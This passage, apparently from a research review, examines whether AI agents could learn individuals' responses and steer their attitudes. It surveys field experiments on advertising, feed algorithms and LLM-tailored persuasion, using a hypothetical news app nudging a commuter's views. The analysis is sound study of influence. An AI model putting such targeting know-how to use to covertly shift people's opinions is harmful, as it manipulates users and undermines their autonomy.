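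The best model the agents found predicted these choices better than four leading models from the literature. It has six parameters for each participant, including how often a sequence should alternate to seem random to that person. The other four models had no parameters for individual participants. The typical participant made only 64 choices.

So AI systems can already identify which differences between people matter in a simple task and estimate them from a short session. But the parameters describe only how someone judges coin flips. The project did not test whether a participant would have the same parameters a month later, and it did not try to change anyone's mind.

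Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, tried to infer a person's memory limit and mistaken beliefs together. Their example is somebody who looks for a phone in odd places, which seems irrational but makes sense if they have forgotten where they last used it.

Their method follows a user through a T-shaped maze. The user sees an object at the start and must remember it to turn towards the matching one later. The program tracks many possible values for how fast the user forgets and, for each value, many guesses about what the user now remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the combinations that made the move likely. It recovered the correct memory limit in fewer than 100 steps.

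The method therefore estimates a mental state and a personal parameter together, as Bagley and Khoshnan's theory requires. However, the users were simulated, and their forgetting followed exactly the model built into the program. The program also had a complete map of the maze. The news app has no record of what the commuter hears at work, so it can't easily tell whether she has forgotten an article or a colleague has talked her out of believing it.

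### Predicting the response to an item

The closest evidence on responses to real content comes from advertising. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed homeowners for about half an hour about windows and doors, then asked them to rate two mailers and two commercials. They built a digital twin of each person from the interview and had it rate the same material.

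For the 139 people whom an AI system interviewed, digital twins built from demographic data predicted ratings on a five-point scale with an error of about 1.08 points. Adding the interview reduced the error only to 1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the person's reaction to one similar advertisement reduced it to 0.85. The error was still 0.74 when the twin was given the person's own explanation of the rating it had to predict.

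A single reaction to a similar item was therefore more useful than half an hour of conversation. This supports Bagley and Khoshnan's idea of learning from responses, but a simpler explanation is that some people rate everything highly, and one rating is enough to reveal that habit. Rating generously can't affect how someone ranks items, and when the homeowners ranked advertising claims, the extra reaction made no significant difference. An agent choosing which of two articles will work better on the commuter has a task more like ranking.

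Nor do the ratings show whether anyone became more inclined to buy the windows.

Language models can sometimes forecast how much a message or other treatment will move people on average. In five experiments by Park and colleagues, the effects on the copies had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were typically about five times as large, and five experiments are too few to establish much. Wang and colleagues' summary of larger studies similarly reports that models often get the direction of an effect right but distort its size. Models have more trouble with interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when an article persuades one type of person and repels another. The forecasts are therefore weakest for the interactions that tailoring depends on.

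Brain scans record a response more directly. In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a small group of people as they watch or read something, and use their brain activity to forecast how it will do with a large audience. The forecast is again about an average, and a news app can't scan its readers.

None of the studies described here asked people for their attitude before and after a media item and then tried to predict each person's change. That change would be hard to predict, because people's answers vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. On survey questions with graded answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between people's answers two weeks apart.

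Suppose answers in the commuter's city are that consistent, and support for the charge has an SD of 25 points. Random variation in a single answer then has a variance of 0.24 × 25², or 150. A measured change is the difference between two answers, so its random variation has a variance of 300. If people's true responses to an article differ by an SD of 3 points, those differences add a variance of only 9.

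A perfect model of each person's response would therefore explain about 3% (9/309) of the differences in measured change, and its predictions would have a correlation of 0.17 with them. An agent could reduce the noise by asking several questions about the charge each time. A low correlation in such a test wouldn't prove that private languages don't exist, and a researcher would need many people or many repeated measurements to detect them.

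### Which data an agent would need

The methods need quite different data, and the companies that run feeds and chat assistants have some of it already.

| Prediction | Data about the person | What platforms and assistants have |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A long interview or hundreds of survey answers | Assistants have conversations, which may cover some of the same ground |
| Choices | The options shown, the choices made and the outcomes | Feeds, shops and games record these on their own services |
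| Memory limits and mistaken beliefs | Every action, and everything the person saw beforehand | Only what happens inside the service |
| Ratings of an item | Reactions to similar items | Likes, viewing times and purchases, which are rough substitutes for ratings |
| Change after an item | Attitudes before and after, with items assigned at random | Rarely, unless the company runs polls or people state their views in conversation |

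A long interview may not be necessary. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 words, the accuracy of the interview copies fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Many regular users of a chat assistant have typed far more than that, but most of it could be about spreadsheets and recipes, whereas the interviews covered people's lives and opinions.

Feeds have the opposite problem. The news app has a long record of what it showed the commuter and what she opened, and it can assign articles at random, as an experimenter would. But apart from her poll answers, it has no record of her attitude after each article. She may tell an assistant what she thinks of the charge before and after it gives her an argument, but only if she brings up the subject and answers frankly.

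### How quickly a model goes out of date

Bagley and Khoshnan treat a private language as fixed in their equations. They recognise that real ones may change, and suggest putting a date on every model so that others can judge whether it is still usable.

When Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks, they found a correlation of 0.95 for personality scores and 0.88 for yes-or-no attitudes, compared with 0.76 for graded ones. A profile of the commuter's personality might therefore stay accurate longer than a record of how strongly she supports the charge. But researchers can't separate real change from careless or uncertain answers with a single retest. They would need to ask again after several different intervals. If agreement were the same after two weeks and after a year, the disagreement would be mostly noise, and if it kept falling, people would be changing.

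Even that would measure only changes in the commuter's answers, and her private language could change while her answers stayed the same. Suppose a colleague shows her that one of the asthma articles exaggerated its figures. She may support the charge as much as before, but the next asthma article won't change how much she supports it.

Change also limits how much an agent can learn from a long record. Suppose an asthma article's effect on the commuter drifts up or down by about 1 point a day, and each daily poll measures the effect with a typical error of 10 points. Without drift, the error of the average would be 10/√n after n answers, so it would fall to 1 point after 100 days. With drift, older answers become less relevant, and the error of the best possible estimate levels off at roughly

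√(daily drift × error of one answer) = √(1 × 10) ≈ 3 points.

Years of older records would add almost nothing to ten fresh answers. If the effect drifted by only 0.1 points a day, the error would level off at 1 point, and about 100 days of answers would be useful.

Nobody appears to have measured this drift for responses to news or advertising. Companies with long records have an advantage if the drift is slow. If it is fast, an old profile is of little use, and an agent that talks to the commuter every day would have the better model.

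## Field experiments on advertising, news and social media feeds

Companies that sell online advertising already have models that predict what the commuter will do next when she opens one of their apps, and they use the predictions to choose which advertisement to show her. Researchers have measured how much such advertisements, as well as news programmes and social media feeds, change what people think and buy. An agent that spent months learning the commuter's private language would need to have larger effects than these to justify the effort.

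### How an auction picks an advertisement

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, instantly auctions the next advertising space in the feed. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, this happens billions of times a day, and the highest bid doesn't always win. The system also considers how likely the user is to engage with the ad and a score for the ad's quality and relevance. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for software developers, explains that each advertiser chooses the outcome it wants and the system uses the probability of that outcome to calculate an effective bid.

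Suppose the campaign for the congestion charge bids $4 for each click on its advertisement, and a car dealer bids $100 for each test drive booked. The platform predicts a 1% chance that the commuter will click and a 0.02% chance that she will book. Showing her the campaign's advertisement is then worth 4 cents, and showing her the dealer's is worth 2 cents, so the campaign wins if the quality scores are similar. A neighbour who has been reading car reviews might have a 0.1% chance of booking, which makes the dealer's advertisement worth 10 cents, so he sees that one instead.

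Feeds rank ordinary posts in much the same way, largely by how likely each user is to click, watch or comment.

These models predict what a person will do after seeing an item, but not how much the item will change what the person does. Suppose an advertisement would raise one shopper's chance of buying a coat this week from 5% to 5.1%, and another's from 1% to 2%. An auction based on predicted purchases favours the first shopper, although the advertisement has ten times as much effect on the second. An agent trying to steer people needs to estimate this effect. A platform can check its predictions of clicks against billions of real clicks, but like any experimenter, it can't observe the effect of an advertisement on a single person.

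### Political advertisements and campaign contact

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Most tested letters, phone calls or visits by canvassers, and a few tested advertisements. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best guess for those was also zero.

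Campaign contact many months before an election often persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before election day. The same methods usually had no effect close to the election. Campaigns did better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. A referendum on the congestion charge would resemble a ballot measure, so the commuter may be easier to persuade about the charge than about a presidential candidate.

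Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of the advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, and then answered a short survey. The average political advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. If the ratings had an SD of about 1.5 points, that is roughly 0.03 SD. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

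The study also bears on how much an agent would gain from knowing a person's group traits. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the most contested states. In three of the four tests for variation in the effects, the results were compatible with no real variation. The exception, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, was the test of candidate ratings with viewers divided by party and state (p = 0.0002), though the variation was small. But party and state are crude categories, and the experiments could not show whether two Democrats in the same state differed in ways an agent could learn.

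A real campaign shows people far more than one or two advertisements. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million social media programme that ran for eight months before the 2020 election. The programme aimed to persuade voters in five contested states to choose Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and mainly targeted people who seemed persuadable and didn't follow politics closely. The researchers measured turnout because official records show who voted, but not whom they voted for.

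On average, the programme didn't change turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden, and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The second figure could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, with a t-statistic of −2.09 reported in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. Both changes would have helped Biden, so the campaign would have gained nothing by showing these advertisements to only one group.

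Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested the effect of removing advertisements instead of adding them. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with non-political ones. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. For another group on Facebook, Meta removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of supporters.

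The researchers detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. They could rule out changes of more than 0.043 SD in most of the attitudes they measured, and of more than 0.024 SD in how favourably people viewed Trump. Removing only the advertisements targeted using campaigns' own data also had no clear effect.

Campaigns showed most of their advertisements to their own supporters, so this result doesn't mean that advertisements fail to persuade undecided voters. Allcott and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans mainly saw advertisements from their own side, and that undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% were meant to raise money and only 26% to persuade. The campaigns used much of their detailed data about people to find supporters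 who might donate.

### Advertisements for products

Bagley and Khoshnan's other main example is advertising that creates a desire for a product. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 American consumer brands. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of a border between television markets, where similar shoppers see different numbers of advertisements for the same brand. The advertisements were not randomly assigned.

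For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.14%, so doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. The estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for roughly two thirds of the brands. More than 80% of the brands lost money on their last dollar of advertising. These were established brands, and advertising may do more for a new product.

Advertisers can spend heavily for years without noticing a poor return, because the return is very hard to measure. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, with large retailers and brokerages. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser with such a result could not tell whether it had lost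 half its money or made a healthy profit.

The effect of an advertisement on purchases is hard to measure because purchases vary far more than the advertisement changes them. Suppose a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average during a campaign, with an SD of $75, because most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit. It breaks even if each person spends 28 cents more, which is less than 0.004 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the retailer needs an experiment with about 2.3 million people. Distinguishing a campaign that breaks even from one that earns a 25% return would take about 36 million.

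Lewis and Rao add that targeting makes cheaper, non-experimental methods misleading. People who see an advertisement buy more than people who don't, but the platform showed it to them partly because they were already likely to buy.

### A month of a different news channel

Regular viewers may watch a news channel for hours every week, far longer than the few seconds an advertisement lasts. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid some regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week instead. Their paper, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), covers 763 viewers, including a comparison group who were not paid to switch.

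After about a month, the viewers who had switched were roughly 5 percentage points more likely to believe that COVID-19 can cause long-term illness, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were 13 points less likely to agree that many more police officers would be shot by activists if Biden won. These changes are much larger than those in most advertising experiments, although the participants were mostly committed Republicans and the election was weeks away. The researchers suggest that each channel leaves out information that the other reports, so switching gave viewers new facts and topics.

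When the payments ended, most viewers went back to their old habits, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared.

The payments also mattered because people who prefer Fox rarely choose to watch CNN for an hour a day. To change the commuter's mind like this, the news app would have to find its own way to keep her reading articles that she might not have picked.

### Changing what a feed shows

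The collaboration between Meta and academics that removed the advertisements also ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Other experiments removed posts that friends had reshared, or reduced content from sources that shared the user's politics. None of these changes affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's summary, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

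Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the chronological feed or the algorithmic one for about seven weeks. Some users had already been using the algorithmic feed and others had not, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

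Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, as in Meta's experiments. But among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, switching it on made views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, those who were switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't change.

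The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts only from 14.6% to 17.1%, but it more than halved the share from news organisations. It also led users to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following these accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so it continues to influence their feeds. If so, an experiment that removes the algorithm can find no effect even though the algorithm changed people's views earlier. Similarly, an experiment that removes advertisements for the last six weeks of a long campaign could miss the effect of advertisements people had already seen.

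Another possible explanation is that users on the chronological feed, who had deliberately turned off the default, respond differently from other people. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality.

Two other teams changed feeds without the platforms' help by asking participants to install a browser extension that rearranged posts as they loaded. Both teams measured affective polarisation, or hostility towards supporters of the other party. A common measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

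In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find hostile political posts on X, such as those supporting violence against opponents. For a week during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. If such ratings have an SD of 20 to 25 degrees, each change is about 0.1 SD.

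When Piccardi and colleagues asked participants whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% said they hadn't noticed anything, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of rearranging or adding posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants over six months. Some promoted posts that both parties might appreciate, and one added articles from reliable news organisations. Together they reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Adding news had one of the largest effects, 0.044 SD, but participants who were shown the added articles also reported worse experiences on the platforms.

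An operator that chooses posts for their effect on attitudes rather than for clicks may lose little of users' attention. Stray and colleagues found that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

In both experiments, an AI system selected content to change people's attitudes, and succeeded. It applied the same rule to everyone in a group and did not learn from how anyone's attitudes changed. The experiments are therefore the closest thing in a real feed to a steering agent without private languages.

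### The effects side by side

The table puts these results together. "Points" means percentage points unless it refers to a scale.

| Study | People or brands | Content and duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | 49 experiments | Campaign contact, various periods | About zero on choice of candidate in general elections |
| Coppock and colleagues | 34,000 people | One or two advertisements, effect measured at once | 0.05 points on a five-point scale; 0.7 points on voting intention, not significant |
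| Aggarwal and colleagues | 2 million people | Online advertisements, 8 months | No average effect on turnout; +0.4 points for Biden leaners, −0.3 for Trump leaners |
| Allcott and colleagues | 62,831 people | Political advertisements removed, 6 weeks | None detected; more than 0.043 SD ruled out for most attitudes |
| Shapiro and colleagues | 288 brands | Television advertisements, several years | About 1% more sales if advertising doubles |
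| Lewis and Rao | 25 experiments, most with millions of people | Online advertisements, one campaign each | Return usually uncertain by more than 100 points |
| Broockman and Kalla | 763 people | CNN instead of Fox News, 1 month | About 5 to 13 points on some beliefs, mostly gone after 2 months |
| Meta's feed experiments | Tens of thousands of people | Chronological feed and other changes, 3 months | None detected on political attitudes |
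| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 people | X's feed, 7 weeks | 0.12 SD on policy and current events |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 people | X's feed, 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people | Fewer or more hostile posts, 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people | Five alternative feeds, 6 months | 0.027 SD less polarisation |

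### Why the effects are small

Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of an election campaign, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care about, so they learn little from a leaflet. It may remind them of one issue, but the other side's messages remind them of others, and most people vote by party label. Since voters also increasingly agree with their own party on the issues, few have a reason to switch.

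Opposing campaigns cancelling out each other's persuasion can't explain these results. The researchers chose at random which individuals a campaign contacted, and its opponents didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't direct their response only at the people who had received the message. If the messages had worked, the people who were contacted would have differed from those who weren't.

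Inattention partly explains why online advertisements have small effects, since people scroll past them. But participants in Coppock and colleagues' experiments watched the advertisements as part of a survey, and more than 90% of those who were asked remembered seeing a campaign advertisement. The effects were still small, so getting the commuter to pay attention would not be enough.

Settled views also matter, but the Fox News viewers had firm opinions and still changed some of their beliefs. Unlike the typical target of an advertisement, they watched many hours of content, much of it new to them, in place of their usual source. Gauthier and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the algorithm changed opinions on current events but not party loyalty. An agent would probably find it easier to change what the commuter thinks about a new traffic study than which party she votes for.

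### Small effects on many people

An effect too small to notice in one person can still decide a close election. If the turnout figures from Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment are right, a campaign that reached a million similar people, half leaning each way, would gain 2,000 votes from its own side, and the other side would lose 1,500. That would change the margin by 3,500 votes. For comparison, Biden won Arizona in 2020 by about 10,500.

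Cheap advertisements can also be worth buying even if their effects are tiny. Facebook's political advertisements cost about $25 per thousand showings. Allcott and colleagues calculate that their results are compatible with anything up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending, compared with an earlier estimate of about 6 for television. So a campaign may have spent its money well even if an experiment with more than 60,000 people finds no effect.

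Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would have larger effects than an experiment on scattered users, because people who feel less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Their extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Their expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by changing the feed for everybody.

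### What an average leaves open

All these figures measure the effects of content that people happened to make or ranking rules they happened to try. An agent that searched for the most persuasive content could have larger effects, for several reasons.

The agent could start by finding a better generic message. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects of the advertisements they tested on candidate ratings averaged 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If that variation is real and follows a bell curve, the best of 20 advertisements would move ratings by about 0.18 points, more than three times the average. But the agent would have to identify the best one. If it used experiments as imprecise as theirs, which each had 1,000 or 2,000 people, the advertisement that appeared best would move ratings by only about 0.11 points. Larger experiments would bring the effect of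 the chosen advertisement closer to 0.18.

It could also find out who can be persuaded. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind Kalla and Broockman's nine experiments, ran trials early in the 2016 campaign to find which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. That is a large gain when the average effect is zero. But Kalla and Broockman warn that the method worked only in some elections, and that the responsive groups were hard to predict without running trials.

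Private languages would matter most for choosing which message to show to whom. Suppose a campaign has 40 advertisements, and each wins over 0.7% of the people who see it and puts nobody off. If the same 0.7% respond to all of them, even perfect knowledge of each person wouldn't help the campaign choose among them. If each advertisement wins over a different 0.7%, an agent that always picked the right one for each person could win over 28%. Each advertisement has an average effect of 0.7 percentage points in both cases, so average effects alone can't be used to distinguish them. Democrats and Republicans respond similarly, which suggests that party doesn't predict who responds to which advertisement, but some other trait might.

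The case for a carefully planned sequence is weaker. In Bagley and Khoshnan's equations, small turns in the same direction add up. If Piccardi and colleagues' one-week effect had kept adding up for six months, it would have reached about 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment found a change of 1.5. The two teams used different rules and slightly different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating the same kind of content soon adds little. An agent might avoid this by changing its approach as the person changes, which neither experiment tried.

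An agent would also struggle to learn one person's responses if they are as small as these. In the retailer example, it took about 2.3 million people to detect the extra 28 cents of spending. An agent that relied on one shopper's purchases would need a similar number of campaigns, all aimed at her. It would have to use something less noisy, such as repeated questions about her opinions, or learn mostly from other people who resemble her.

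## Experiments on tailoring messages to the person

Researchers have tested whether different messages persuade different people or all persuade the same people by giving some participants a message chosen or written for them and others a message not tailored to them.

### What tailoring can gain

The most that tailoring can gain is the average effect when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the effect of the best generic message. If τᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, then

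gain = averageᵢ [ maxₘ τᵢ(m) ] − maxₘ [ averageᵢ τᵢ(m) ].

Say the news app has two articles about the congestion charge and two equal-sized groups of readers. The table shows how many points each article adds to a reader's support.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 to everybody | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Message 2 to everybody | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The right message for each group | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
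| The wrong message for each group | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best generic message is message 1, which yields 4 points. Perfect matching yields 4.5, so the app can gain at most half a point by telling its readers apart.

The app also has to tell the two groups apart accurately. If it puts 75% of readers in the right group, group A moves by 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25 points and group B by 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75. The average is 4, the same as sending everyone message 1. At 60% accuracy the average falls to 3.7, so tailoring does worse than sending everyone message 1. This loss happens only if the app overestimates the accuracy of its guesses, because with a correct estimate it would send everyone message 1.

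The example also shows how an experiment can exaggerate the gain from tailoring. If a researcher compares readers who got the right message with readers who got the wrong one, the difference will be 2 points, four times the true gain over message 1.

Even if some people are easier to persuade than others, the same message may work best for everyone. If message 1 moved group A by 8 points and group B by 1, and message 2 moved them by 4 and 0.5, group A would be much easier to persuade, but message 1 would still be best for both groups. A campaign could target its spending at group A, but it would have no reason to tailor its messages.

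### Advertisements matched to personality

In the best-known field experiments, the persuader knew very little about each person. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues relied on a single Facebook "Like" per person. They used a database of millions of users' Likes and personality scores to find Likes associated with particular traits. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. They then bought Facebook advertisements aimed at people with those Likes.

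The first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and both kinds were shown to each group. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, but they were no more likely to click.

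That figure compares a message that matches the audience with one that doesn't. The published counts also allow a comparison with a generic message. The table shows purchases per 100,000 people reached, with the two audiences weighted equally.

| Advertisement | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert version to everybody | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| Extravert version to everybody | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
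| Matched version | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |

The retailer could have shown everyone the introvert version and sold to 13.6 people in every 100,000. Matching the version to the person raised this to 15.1, a gain of 11% rather than 54%. The 11% is uncertain because it depends on extraverts buying more after seeing the extravert version (117 purchases against 90, from audiences of similar size), and that difference could be due to chance.

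The second experiment advertised a crossword app, with one version for people high in openness, a trait that involves curiosity and a taste for novelty, and another for people low in it. Matching the version to the person was no better than showing everyone the low-openness version. Among people low in openness, 9.6 per 1,000 installed the app after seeing the low-openness version and 4.1 after seeing the other. People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after seeing the low-openness version (5.4 against 4.8 per 1,000, not a significant difference).

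Only the third experiment had a standard advertisement for comparison. It advertised a puzzle game to people who liked similar games and were introverted on average. The company's usual advertisement promised intense action, while the tailored one offered a way to wind down after a hard day. The tailored one got 30% more clicks and 15% more installs. It may have been a better advertisement for any audience, although Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that this isn't the whole explanation.

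All three experiments share another problem. In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the designs don't rule out other differences between the people who saw each advertisement. Facebook's system decided who within an audience saw which version, rather than assigning versions at random. If the system predicted that the extravert version would appeal to frequent shoppers, it would have shown them that version more often, making it seem more persuasive than it was.

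Braun and Schwartz (2024) found that even the tools platforms provide for comparing advertisements show each advertisement to a different mix of users, in a way the advertiser can't detect. Matz and colleagues' results held up when they adjusted for age, but the platform's predictions depend on much more than age.

Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by showing advertisements to survey participants. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, published in 2024, used generative AI to match political advertisements to personality and found small but consistent effects in four studies. It expresses these effects as the number of people per 100,000 who would newly rate an advertisement above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale. The apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match adds 2,490 people, while going from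 the worst match to the best adds 11,405.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a pop-up warning would protect people from political advertisements matched to their personality. In three studies, the matched advertisements kept their persuasive advantage despite the warning. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, and found that these influenced people more than unpersonalised messages. The seven small studies had 1,788 participants in total.

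### Political messages chosen for the voter

Political consultants were selling this kind of tailoring, often called microtargeting, well before language models could write the messages, and the firm Cambridge Analytica made it notorious. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested it in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They showed advertisements about a policy to a large sample and used machine learning to estimate which advertisement worked best on which kind of person. They then compared choosing advertisements this way with picking one at random and with showing everyone the one that had done best on average.

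When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, microtargeting was more persuasive than the simpler methods by an estimated 70% or more. This is some of the best evidence that knowing a person's traits can improve on a generic message. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment, where the campaign chose which policy to talk about. MIT News and MIT Sloan both report that choosing advertisements by one attribute worked as well as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values.

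*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested a similar method during the 2020 American presidential election, with five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. The study showed some participants one of the advertisements at random and used their reactions to train a model, which chose an advertisement for each of the others. Among people who were not aligned with a party and hadn't voted yet, the study found that the model's choices raised the share with a negative view of Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1.

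These are large effects for political advertising, but they apply to only part of the sample, and the comparison was a random advertisement. If one of the five advertisements was much better than the rest, a model that showed it to everybody would also have beaten random choice. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from tailoring and how much from finding a good generic message.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote new messages instead of choosing among existing ones. Participants reported up to nine facts about themselves, such as age, education and party, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each of them a 200-word message on one of four political issues. Other participants got a message tailored to incorrect facts about them, or the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing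 anything about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

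Overall, the generic messages did at least as well as the correctly tailored ones, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages moved opinion more than five times as far as wrongly tailored ones, but a generic message did better than either. Without the generic messages, a researcher would have concluded that tailoring worked very well. Messages based on nine facts about the reader were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one.

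A tailored message can do worse than a generic one because GPT-4 wrote new text, unlike the app in the worked example. To tailor an argument to a 50-year-old Republican with a degree, it may have had to leave out its strongest general argument. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive case for these policies may have little to do with who the reader is. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or treat all members of a group as if they thought alike. Those would be matching errors, which a better model might avoid.

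*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* similarly found that AI messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that neither customising a message nor letting people talk with the AI was demonstrably better than one generic message.

### Debates with an opponent who knows your profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely quoted result in favour of tailoring. In the experiment, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on topics such as school uniforms, each arguing an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

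Participants who debated GPT-4 with a profile of them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than participants who debated a person without one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the participants would reach a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the odds are 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes them 1.81 to 1, so about 64% would reach that level after debating GPT-4 with a profile.

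The 81.2% figure combines two changes, from a human opponent to GPT-4 and from no profile to a profile, but people often take it as the effect of the profile alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, presents it as a comparison with a persuader that lacked personal data, and as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

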